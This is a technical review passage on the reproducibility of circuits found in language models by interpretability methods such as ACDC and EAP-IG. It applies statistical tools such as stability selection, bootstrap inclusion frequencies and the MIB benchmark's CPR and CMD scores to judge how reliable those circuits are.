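Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the swap test in their word-frequency study. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. Besides the four frequency bands, they used a control condition that sampled from all four in proportion to how often the words occur in the model's training text. Three draws per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 ACDC circuits. For each model, they used the control condition to choose a single threshold, so that it would not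 favour any band.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits that shared fewer than half of their combined edges were almost interchangeable. Testing a circuit on another draw from its own band changed its accuracy by less than 2%. The evidence is weakest for the smallest model, because it often couldn't do the task.

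The averages hide an asymmetry. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits having more edges. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation.

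Their finding that band-specific edges also help on other bands is harder to interpret. Adding one band's specific edges to those common to all five conditions raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on the same band. But in every model, the same-band gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added all of a band's remaining edges, including some that other bands also use, which would be expected to help on those bands too. The whole-circuit accuracies in the table don't have this problem.

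In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted prompt at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so the test is better evidence of how the model stores the answer than of how it finds it.

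### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

A finding of no difference means little if the method can't detect one. To test whether theirs could, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

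The same procedure gave very different results here. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, but this doesn't show that it would detect a subtle one in a pretrained model. The main experiment did, however, have enough data to detect own-band advantages of about one to three percentage points.

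### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The answer also depends on how the analyst runs the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any head or MLP block that has at least one selected edge. If the circuit contains one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the source-level test keeps the other 49 as well.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was 12–62% at edge level and 51–99% at source level, depending on the model. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A source-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. It can also hide disagreement, because two circuits with different edges may keep the same components. For example, Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.64 for components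 and 0.041 for edges. Much of the component overlap is chance, however, because each circuit used about 70% of all components.

### Is there a shared core?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, largely because they count different things as shared. Chen and colleagues say that repeated searches don't converge on a common core, while Bayat Makou and colleagues report a core that accounts for nearly all of the circuit's function.

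Chen and colleagues require an edge to appear in all 20 runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues' core also does badly under a similarly strict rule. The edges common to all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model and only 14% in the 1.4B model. Their successful core is a majority core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M, it closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. It also recovered almost all of the circuit's accuracy on subject–verb agreement.

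The searches also had different aims. Chen and colleagues pushed DiscoGP away from edges it had already used, which shows how different a working circuit can be. Bayat Makou and colleagues reran ACDC with the same settings, so their results show what one method usually finds. A majority core could partly reflect ACDC's fixed search order, if that order makes ACDC keep the same one of two interchangeable edges in most runs. Chen and colleagues also zeroed the edges left out of a circuit, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly patched them, so the circuits had to work under different conditions.

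Chen and colleagues' strict core is the stronger one when judged by what its edges can do alone, since 11 edges achieve more than 90% accuracy on IOI. The results are compatible if a small group of edges accounts for most of the performance and many others can supply the remainder. They don't show that the same would hold for other methods or for less artificial tasks. The studies also share an author, Jingcheng Niu, so they are not fully independent.

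Even a core of components that always recurs may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that much of each single-prompt circuit consists of components that recur across the task's prompts, and that removing these does more damage than removing random ones. But removing one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Some of the recurring components may therefore be ones the model needs for almost any task. By contrast, circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but only a small fraction of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

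### When disagreement says something about the model

When an analyst has reason to expect the same circuit on different inputs, failing to find it is informative. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this on addition in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored every edge on each subtask. Sun then compared the edge rankings between subtasks by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Because this method uses no cut-off, it avoids the instability of turning close scores into yes-or-no decisions.

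The subtasks formed about five groups at a correlation threshold of 0.6. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although $a + b$ equals $b + a$. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes the separate circuits as a sign that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't matter.

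The circuits alone wouldn't prove this interpretation. Swapping the numbers moves the digits to different positions, so even a model that added perfectly might need different edges to collect them. The drop in accuracy makes the interpretation plausible, but its link to the difference in circuits is a correlation in one model.

In Sun's second case, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "True", "False" and "not", parentheses never change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits when Sun added them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits ought to differ for these expressions, and they did, while accuracy stayed about the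 same. Low overlap was therefore a warning sign only where the two kinds of input required the same computation.

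## How do stability selection and bootstrap inclusion frequencies work?

To see which components of a circuit another search would find again, an analyst can repeat the search many times on slightly different data and count how often each component turns up. The overlap between two circuits doesn't show this. Statisticians developed the repeat-and-count approach for regression, where the simplest version reports how often each variable was selected. Stability selection also keeps only the variables above a set frequency and sets an upper bound on the expected number of mistakes among them.

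### Counting selections

To get bootstrap inclusion frequencies, the analyst:

1. draws a bootstrap sample;
2. runs the whole selection procedure on it, including any step that chooses a penalty or a model size;
3. repeats this $B$ times, often 100 to 1,000, and records $f_j$, the share of runs that select variable $j$.

De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression*, trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Gong. In *The bootstrap and identification of prognostic factors* (1985), Chen and George repeated a stepwise selection on 100 bootstrap samples of data from 224 children with leukaemia. In 1992 Sauerbrei and Schumacher developed a method that uses how often each variable was selected to choose the final model. They also examined which variables tended to appear together and which tended to replace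 each other.

Inclusion frequencies show how consistently each variable is selected, which a single selection cannot. In *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020) used backward elimination on data from 4,769 men, 232 of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The procedure kept seven variables, which standard software would all list in the same way. When Wallisch and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 random halves of the data, age, blood pressure medication and smoking appeared at least 98% of the time. The other four ranged from 68% for protein in the urine down to 39% for diabetes.

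Heinze and colleagues want software to print the inclusion frequency of every candidate variable, including those left out of the final model. They also want it to report the frequencies of whole models and pairs of variables, and to estimate how much selection inflates each coefficient. In their body fat data, biceps circumference was selected in 43% of the bootstrap models, and its coefficient in those models was on average about twice as large as in the model with all the variables. According to *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, some authors advise against selecting variables from the data at all, while others accept it if the sample is large and the analyst checks stability.

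An inclusion frequency depends on the selection method as well as the variable. When Lima and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples for each of ten methods, some variables had a frequency above 90% under one method and below 10% under another. Reporting that an edge has a frequency of 95% therefore means little without also naming the method and its settings.

There is also no natural inclusion frequency above which a variable counts as important. One way to set a cut-off is to add a variable that can't matter. *Revisiting Pearl’s influenza studies by bootstrapping for forward variable selection* adds a column of random numbers, redrawn for each of 2,500 bootstrap samples, and uses its inclusion frequency to calibrate the cut-off. For circuits, an analyst could create an artificial edge by randomly flipping the sign of a real edge's score on each prompt. The artificial edge's scores would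 vary as much as the real edge's, but their true average would be zero.

### Bootstrap samples or half-samples

The bootstrap selects useless predictors too often. Suppose such a predictor must pass a test at the 5% level. Its estimate in the original data differs from zero by a chance error. The estimate in a bootstrap sample includes that error and adds another of about the same size, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the value used in the test. The predictor then passes about 17% of the time. A random half of the data contains no repeats and is a smaller sample from the same population, so the predictor passes 5% of the time, as it should.

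De Bin and colleagues also found this in simulations where 6 of 25 variables mattered. Subsamples drawn without replacement selected an unrelated variable 5.8% of the time, and bootstrap samples did so noticeably more often. On a real dataset about lung function, 10,000 subsamples produced 927 different models, while 10,000 bootstrap samples produced 5,154. Wallisch and colleagues simulated datasets of 750 cases, and backward elimination found exactly the right model 18.8% of the time. On average, it found that model in 12.4% of half-samples and 2.4% of bootstrap samples. The Wallisch team recommends half-samples for inclusion frequencies, although they tend to understate the frequencies of variables that matter, because smaller samples make real effects harder to detect.

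This advice matters less for circuits, because EAP-IG and ACDC compare a score with a cut-off rather than run a significance test. The average score over a random half of the prompts varies around the full dataset's average almost exactly as much as a bootstrap average does, so half-sampling and bootstrapping should give similar inclusion frequencies. Half-samples are safer for methods that train on the prompts, which could overfit repeated ones.

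With both kinds of resampling, an edge's selection frequency can be far from the rate at which fresh samples would select it. Suppose an edge's true effect lies exactly at the cut-off, so the method would select it in half of all fresh samples. If its average score in one dataset is one standard error too high, about 84% of resamples will select it, because they scatter around that average rather than the true effect. If the average is one standard error too low, about 16% will. Across datasets, the frequency for such an edge is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it exceeds 90% in one dataset out of ten. Drawing more resamples doesn't correct this, but using fresh prompts does, and a circuit analyst can often generate them easily.

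### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed the following procedure, which works with any selection method:

1. Draw half of the cases at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half, with settings that make it select about $q$ of the $p$ candidates.
3. Repeat, usually about 100 times.
4. Keep every candidate that appears in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs.

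They suggest a threshold $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that results change little within that range. The analyst can also run several penalty settings on each half and use each variable's highest frequency across those settings. In that case, $q$ counts every variable that enters at any setting.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data from 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with 4,088 gene measurements as predictors. They shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, which destroyed any real relationship between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. Only three of the six intact genes stood out from the shuffled ones with the ordinary lasso, while at least four did with stability selection. All six stood out when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also varied the lasso's penalty at random from gene to gene in each run. This randomised lasso can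 find the right variables even where Zhao and Yu's condition for the ordinary lasso fails.

The main attraction of stability selection is its limit on mistakes. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant variables that it keeps, then under assumptions discussed below

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

GPT-2 small has $p = 32{,}491$ edges. If each run selects $q = 400$ of them, $q^2/p$ is 4.9. At a threshold of 0.9, dividing this by $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$ gives about 6 expected false selections. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces the divisor to 0.2 and raises the expected number to about 25.

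| Edges per run | $\pi = 0.6$ | $\pi = 0.75$ | $\pi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 24.6 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| 987 | 150 | 60 | 37 |

The last row uses the average size of Chen and colleagues' DiscoGP circuits. The limit is proportional to $q^2$, so doubling the circuit size quadruples it.

The limit applies to the number of mistakes, which *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) calls the per-family error rate, not to the share of selected edges that are false. Six false edges are a minor problem if 300 pass the threshold, but if only 12 pass, half of them could be false.

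Repeated subsampling can be impractical with slow methods. If running time is proportional to the number of prompts, 100 half-samples take as long as 50 full runs. Based on timings by Bhaskar and colleagues, that would be about 18 minutes for EAP and 11 days for ACDC on 200 IOI prompts.

### What the bound assumes

The formula requires the cases to be independent draws from one population. The selection method must also do no worse than random guessing; that is, it must pick at least as large a share of the relevant variables as of the irrelevant ones. Finally, the irrelevant variables must be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. Each irrelevant variable must therefore be equally likely to be selected.

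Independence is easy to arrange if the analyst generates prompts at random, but it fails if the dataset contains near-copies, since the two halves may then contain nearly identical prompts. Most discovery methods probably do better than guessing. Exchangeability is the problem, because edges from components with large, variable outputs have noisier EAP scores and are more likely to cross the cut-off by luck. When an analyst builds the circuit outwards from the output, as Hanna and colleagues do, an edge can enter only if it leads to a node already in the circuit. An unimportant edge into a node that is always included is therefore far more likely to be selected than an equally unimportant edge elsewhere.

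The formula's limit on false selections can be several times too low. Suppose that 200 edges are strong enough to enter every circuit, another 400 lie just below the cut-off, and the remaining 31,891 never get in. Each run selects the 200 strong edges and about half of the 400 weak ones, so $q = 400$ and the formula allows about 6 false selections at $\pi = 0.9$. But the frequency of an edge this close to the cut-off exceeds 90% in one dataset out of ten, so the expected number is about 40. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that the 200 places left in each run are spread over all 32,291 weak edges, when they all go to the same 400.

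This example also depends on calling an edge false if its effect is just below the cut-off. In a regression, a selection is false if the true coefficient is zero. But almost every edge in a network may have some effect, and if so, that definition would make almost no selection false, and the bound would be true but useless. An analyst can instead choose a minimum effect that matters, such as a given change in the logit difference under patching, and count any edge with a smaller effect as false. This definition is about the model, and the analyst can check it by patching the selected edges on new prompts. But it doesn't restore exchangeability, because edges just under the minimum will still be selected more often than edges with no effect.

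### Complementary pairs

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) avoids the problem by changing both the sampling and the guarantee. Its method splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and runs the selection on both, instead of drawing each half separately. The paper recommends 50 such pairs, for 100 runs.

The proof is short. Let $\rho_e$ be the probability that the method selects edge $e$ from a fresh sample half the size of the dataset. The two halves of a pair share no prompts, so both select the edge with probability $\rho_e^2$. Now suppose that both halves select it in a share $s$ of the pairs. In every other pair at most one half does, so the edge's overall frequency is at most $s + (1-s)/2$. For the frequency to reach $\pi$, $s$ must be at least $2\pi - 1$, which is 80% of the pairs when $\pi = 0.9$. The expected value of $s$ is $\rho_e^2$, and a quantity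 that is never negative can't often be far above its mean (this is Markov's inequality). Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{edge } e \text{ passes}) \le \frac{\rho_e^2}{2\pi - 1}.$$

An edge with a 10% selection probability passes a threshold of 0.9 at most 1.25% of the time. This holds for any selection method and any number of pairs, without assuming exchangeability. If every irrelevant edge has a selection probability of at most $q/p$, adding up the bounds over all edges gives Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula.

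Shah and Samworth don't define noise variables at all. They argue that stability selection can only be expected to keep what the underlying method usually selects and to drop what it rarely selects. Their guarantee covers all the edges whose selection probability is at or below some level $\theta$:

$$E(\text{such edges kept}) \le \frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1}\; E(\text{such edges in one half-sample run}).$$

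Their default for $\theta$ is the average selection probability, $q/p$. With 400 edges per run, that is 1.2%. At $\pi = 0.9$, the procedure keeps at most 1.5% as many edges with selection probability at or below $\theta$ as a single run does. The worst case is again about 6 edges, but now without the doubtful assumption. However, the guarantee at this level doesn't cover edges selected 10% or 50% of the time. The analyst can raise $\theta$ to 0.5 to include them. In the example above, where each run contains 200 edges with a selection probability of about one half, the limit becomes $0.5/0.8 \times 200 = 125$. That is above the 40 we expect, but too loose to be of much use.

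The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the method selects the right edges. In Zhao and Yu's example, the lasso adds an irrelevant third predictor in practically every large sample, so stability selection would keep that predictor at any threshold. It will likewise keep an edge whose EAP score is consistently too high.

Markov's inequality allows for extreme cases that seldom arise, so the limit it gives is often far above the real number of errors, and the procedure keeps too few variables. Shah and Samworth derive tighter limits by assuming that the frequencies of rarely selected variables follow a smooth distribution with a single peak, of a kind they saw throughout their simulations. They tested both limits on gene data from 62 samples of cancerous and normal colon tissue, allowing 0.1 expected errors and selecting about eight genes per run. The procedure kept an average of 0.5 genes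 with the Markov limit and 2.3 with the tighter one. The tighter limit also reduced the error in telling cancerous tissue from normal tissue from about 28% to 17%.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann use a variable's highest frequency over all penalty settings. *Integrated path stability selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024) integrates over the settings instead, so a variable can't pass just because its frequency happened to be high at one of them. Its limits on false positives are orders of magnitude tighter, and it finds significantly more true variables for the same amount of computation. For circuits, the natural counterpart to the penalty would be ACDC's threshold or the number of edges in EAP-IG.

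*2D Stability Selection* (2026) extends Shah and Samworth's result to selection methods that add random noise to the data, and to any set of variables the analyst fixes in advance. One condition that matters for circuits is that the method must draw its noise separately for each half. Suppose whether DiscoGP selects an edge depends only on the random seed, and half of all seeds lead to its selection. Both halves of a pair then select the edge 25% of the time if they use separate seeds, but 50% of the time if they share one, and the proof no longer holds with a shared seed. Any setting the analyst tunes must also be fixed beforehand or computed from one half alone.

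### When redundant variables split the vote

An edge can have a frequency of 50% because its score is close to the cut-off, or because another edge replaces it in the other runs. Edges that replace each other share the selections between them, as the two correlated predictors did in the earlier regression example, and *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* warns that an analyst who judges each by its own frequency may reject both.

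The problem gets worse as the number of substitutes grows. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider a hidden variable observed only through several equally good proxies. The lasso tends to pick one proxy at random, so with ten proxies, each is selected about 10% of the time. They simulated 200 cases with ten such proxies, ten independent variables with weaker real effects, and 80 useless variables. Any of the proxies was the best single predictor, yet many of the weaker variables were selected more often. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso.

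Sauerbrei and Schumacher's remedy was to tabulate the selections of two variables jointly. Two edges that each appear in 50 of 100 runs could produce either of these patterns:

| Selected in the run | Unrelated edges | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 0 |
| Only A | 25 | 50 |
| Only B | 25 | 50 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 |

In the cardiovascular data, diabetes was selected in 39% of the half-samples and triglycerides (a type of blood fat) in 32%. If the two were selected independently, both would appear together in about 12.6% of half-samples, but they did in only 5.5%. Wallisch and colleagues conclude that the two compete for selection, and that someone who saw only the final model would miss how arbitrary the choice of diabetes over triglycerides is.

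A joint table can't prove that two edges are redundant. If a method always keeps exactly $n$ edges, two unrelated edges may rarely be selected together because there is only room for one of them. The 464 edges in Méloux and colleagues' grid for the greater-than task also form more than 100,000 pairs, so in 100 runs some pairs will rarely be selected together just by chance. The analyst can test a suspicious pair by removing both edges. If the damage is much greater than the two single removals would suggest, the edges are probably substitutes.

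Faletto and Bien's solution is to group variables that carry the same signal and count a cluster as selected whenever a run selects at least one of its members. If ten substitutes are each selected in 10% of runs, their cluster's frequency is close to 100%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already mentioned counting clusters this way, and Faletto and Bien prove that it keeps the same kind of error control. They then combine the cluster's members into a weighted average, giving more weight to those selected more often.

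But large clusters can pass by luck. If 50 unimportant edges each have a 1.2% chance of selection and enter independently, nearly half of all runs will include at least one of them. The error control doesn't rule this out, because it covers only clusters with a low selection probability. The analyst should therefore compare a cluster's frequency with those of randomly chosen groups of the same size, and should define the clusters before looking at the frequencies.

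Choosing the clusters is also harder in a network than in a regression. Faletto and Bien group variables by correlation, but two edges can carry almost identical signals to parts of the network that do different jobs, and two edges with different signals can each be enough to produce the right answer. Removing edges together is a better guide to which ones belong in the same cluster. Votes can split between substitutes only if something that affects the choice varies between runs. With ACDC, the analyst has to vary both the prompts and the search order, because otherwise one of two substitutes could get a frequency of 100% and the other 0%.

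*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) suggests leaving out a random subset of the candidates in each run, so that a variable has some runs in which its rival is unavailable. In a circuit search, this would mean patching a random set of edges from the start, which could damage the behaviour being studied.

*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) instead votes on whole models. It runs a selection method on many resamples, counts the votes for each model, and returns every model that is close enough to first place. Usually this is a single model, but when two are nearly tied it returns both. If one case is removed from the data, the new set will therefore nearly always share at least one model with the original. For two correlated predictors, the method could report "either $x_1$ or $x_2$", which is more accurate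 than choosing one or rejecting both. However, it works only if the same model is selected in more than one resample. Circuits with hundreds of edges almost never repeat exactly, so each would get one vote. To use the method, an analyst would need a short list of candidate circuits or a coarser description of them.

### How precise is a frequency?

A frequency is itself an estimate. If $B$ runs are independent, its standard error is

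$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{B}},$$

so a frequency of 0.80 from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.04, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. With 20 runs, the standard error would be 0.09.

The formula gives zero when an edge appears in every run, which is too optimistic. We can instead calculate a lower bound on the edge's selection probability. An edge with selection probability $\rho$ appears in all 20 runs with probability $\rho^{20}$, which falls to 5% at $\rho = 0.86$. If an edge appears in all 20 runs, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its selection probability is at least 86%. To conclude that it is at least 95%, we would need the edge to appear in 59 runs out of 59.

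These limits apply to an edge that the analyst picked before seeing the results. If a network had 100 edges with a true inclusion probability of 0.86, about five of them would appear in all 20 runs by chance, and an analyst who then reported the edges that appeared in every run would include those five. The analyst can avoid this by using one batch of runs to pick the edges and a second batch to estimate their frequencies.

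The independence requirement is also strict. Twenty searches with different seeds on the same prompts are independent tests of the seed, but they share whatever is unusual about those prompts. A hundred half-samples of one dataset likewise share its chance errors. The standard error of 0.04 then measures only how close the result is likely to be to what infinitely many half-samples of that dataset would give. The result can be much further from the true selection probability, as the edge at the cut-off showed. Running the search on 100 fresh sets of prompts removes this problem.

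### Agreement beyond chance

Frequencies describe components one at a time. To describe the stability of a whole selection, most circuit studies average the Jaccard index over pairs of runs, but the index that chance alone would produce depends on circuit size. If each of two random circuits keeps a share $r$ of the candidates, the expected index is approximately

$$\frac{r}{2 - r},$$

which is 0.005 when circuits keep 1% of the edges, 0.05 at 10% and 0.33 at 50%.

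Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed a measure in 2018 that corrects for this. For $M$ runs that select $\bar q$ edges on average, it is

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_e \frac{M}{M-1}\, f_e (1 - f_e)}{\frac{\bar q}{p}\left(1 - \frac{\bar q}{p}\right)}.$$

The numerator measures how much each edge's inclusion varies from run to run, averaged over all edges. It is zero if every edge is always in or always out. The denominator is what that average would be if every run selected its edges at random. The measure is 1 when all runs agree and about 0 when they agree no more than random circuits would, whatever the circuit size. For two circuits of equal size, it reduces to $(s - r)/(1 - r)$, where $s$ is the share of edges they have in common.

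Applying it to results from earlier sections gives these approximate values:

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Shared edges | Expected by chance | $\hat\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, word copying, Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 89% | 31% | 0.83 |
| ACDC, word copying, Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 56% | 3% | 0.54 |
| DiscoGP, IOI, two seeds | 0.19 | 31% | 3% | 0.29 |

"Shared edges" is the share of each circuit's edges that the other also contains. In the first two rows, correcting for chance overlap narrows the gap between the two models only slightly, from 33 percentage points of shared edges to 0.29 on the corrected scale, so chance explains little of the lower stability of larger Pythia models.

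The correction is limited because it assumes that chance would select every edge with equal probability, when in practice the candidates are far fewer than the full list. If two circuits of 100 edges were drawn at random from the 464 edges that Méloux and colleagues found for greater-than, they would share about 22 edges and score 0.21, even though neither would contain any information about which of the 464 matter. The measure also treats a swap between two redundant edges the same as any other disagreement.

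*On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) applies this measure to the runs inside stability selection to find a penalty that gives high stability with as little loss of predictive accuracy as possible. Accuracy has to be considered because a circuit search tuned for stability alone could return a single edge that every run finds, as EAP-IG did for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and leave out most of what a harder task requires.

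## Does resampling improve the circuits that are found?

Inclusion frequencies describe how unstable a selection is but don't change it. Some researchers also use them to build the circuit, discarding edges that are selected inconsistently across resamples. Whether this improves the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. One such filter improved a standard score of circuit quality in every case its developers tried, but worsened another score in most of them.

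### Two scores for circuit quality

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares discovery methods instead of single circuits. A method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness $f$ of each. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

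CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

The scores differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose some edges add 5 to the logit difference, others subtract 2, and the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful edges scores 5, so its faithfulness is 1.67. The excess over 1 improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the right answer.

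A set of circuits with a CPR far above 1 cannot also do very well on CMD, because CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1. In practice, the benchmark uses different circuits for the two metrics. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR, so harmful edges come last, and by absolute score for CMD.

Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the area, while circuits with fewer than 2% of them, the size Hanna and colleagues were looking for, account for about 2%.

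### Filtering out edges with uncertain scores

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry to a competition based on this benchmark, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that EAP-IG gave some edges a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges changed sign for GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% did for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions about an object's colour.

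Their filter works as follows:

1. Draw ten bootstrap samples of the training prompts and compute every edge's EAP-IG score on each.
2. Take the mean of each edge's ten scores and put a 95% confidence interval around it.
3. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side.
4. Build the circuit from the remaining edges, using their mean scores.

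Edges that change sign mostly have scores close to zero. If an edge's true average is one standard error from zero, its score will take both signs across ten independent samples about 82% of the time. At three standard errors, the chance is about 1%. Edges with scores near zero rarely make it into a small circuit, so the filter should matter most for large circuits, which also dominate the two scores.

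The table gives results on validation prompts for circuits that were all built with the usual greedy method. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the results here are for its easier part. Gemma-2 is a Google model.

| Model and task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
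| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR improved in all six cases, while CMD got worse in four, by a factor of eleven for Qwen on IOI.

A likely reason is that the filter limits how large a circuit can grow. With all edges present, faithfulness is 1. In the CPR circuits, the helpful edges enter first and push faithfulness well above 1, and later edges bring it back down, so filtering out the later edges raises CPR. In the CMD circuits, those later edges help because they bring the circuit closer to the full model. A thousand edges that each add 0.001 to the logit difference add 1 in total, even though each edge alone may be impossible to tell from zero.

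Another experiment by Nikankin and colleagues fits this explanation. They reserved a minimum share of each circuit for edges with positive scores, which should raise faithfulness. Adding this rule to the filter roughly halved CMD in the three cases where the filter had done the most harm, so the filtered circuits had probably fallen short of the full model rather than overshot it.

Researchers also disagree about whether CMD is a fair test. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* argues that a method which correctly identifies strong harmful edges will include them early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its CMD. The 2025 paper reports the score anyway. The objection is partly valid for small circuits, but a circuit whose output is far from the model's is still an incomplete account of the model.

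### The interval is too narrow

The filter's confidence interval for edge $e$ is

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{B}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the $B = 10$ bootstrap runs. The division by $\sqrt{B}$ is a mistake if the interval is supposed to show how uncertain the edge's score is. Each run already averages over a full-sized sample of prompts, so the spread between runs, $\sigma_e$, is itself an estimate of the standard error. The usual 95% interval would be $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e$, which is 3.2 times as wide.

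The narrower interval accounts only for the randomness of the resampling, not for the uncertainty from using this particular set of prompts. With a threshold of zero, an edge with no true average effect should pass the filter 5% of the time, but with this formula it passes about 57% of the time.

More runs make the problem worse. The interval keeps shrinking even though the prompts contain no new information, so an edge with no effect would pass about 47% of the time with five runs, 63% with fifteen and 95% with a thousand. An analyst who added runs to be more careful would end up with almost no filter beyond the threshold.

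Nikankin and colleagues compared five, ten and fifteen runs, in effect three levels of strictness. Filtered circuits had higher CPR than unfiltered ones at every level on IOI and ARC, but not on multiple choice, where Qwen's CPR was 1.24 without the filter, 1.39 with five runs and 1.08 with fifteen. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts and 50 validation prompts, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

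The CPR gains hold for the filter Nikankin and colleagues ran, but that filter was milder than a 95% confidence rule. A corrected interval would remove more edges, which could raise CPR further and make CMD worse if the explanation above is right.

### Results on new prompts

Nikankin and colleagues also used the validation results to help choose their final methods, so the test prompts are a fairer check. For CPR they combined the filter with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score instead of adding edges one by one. This combination beat the unfiltered greedy method in four of six cases. For CMD they left the filter out.

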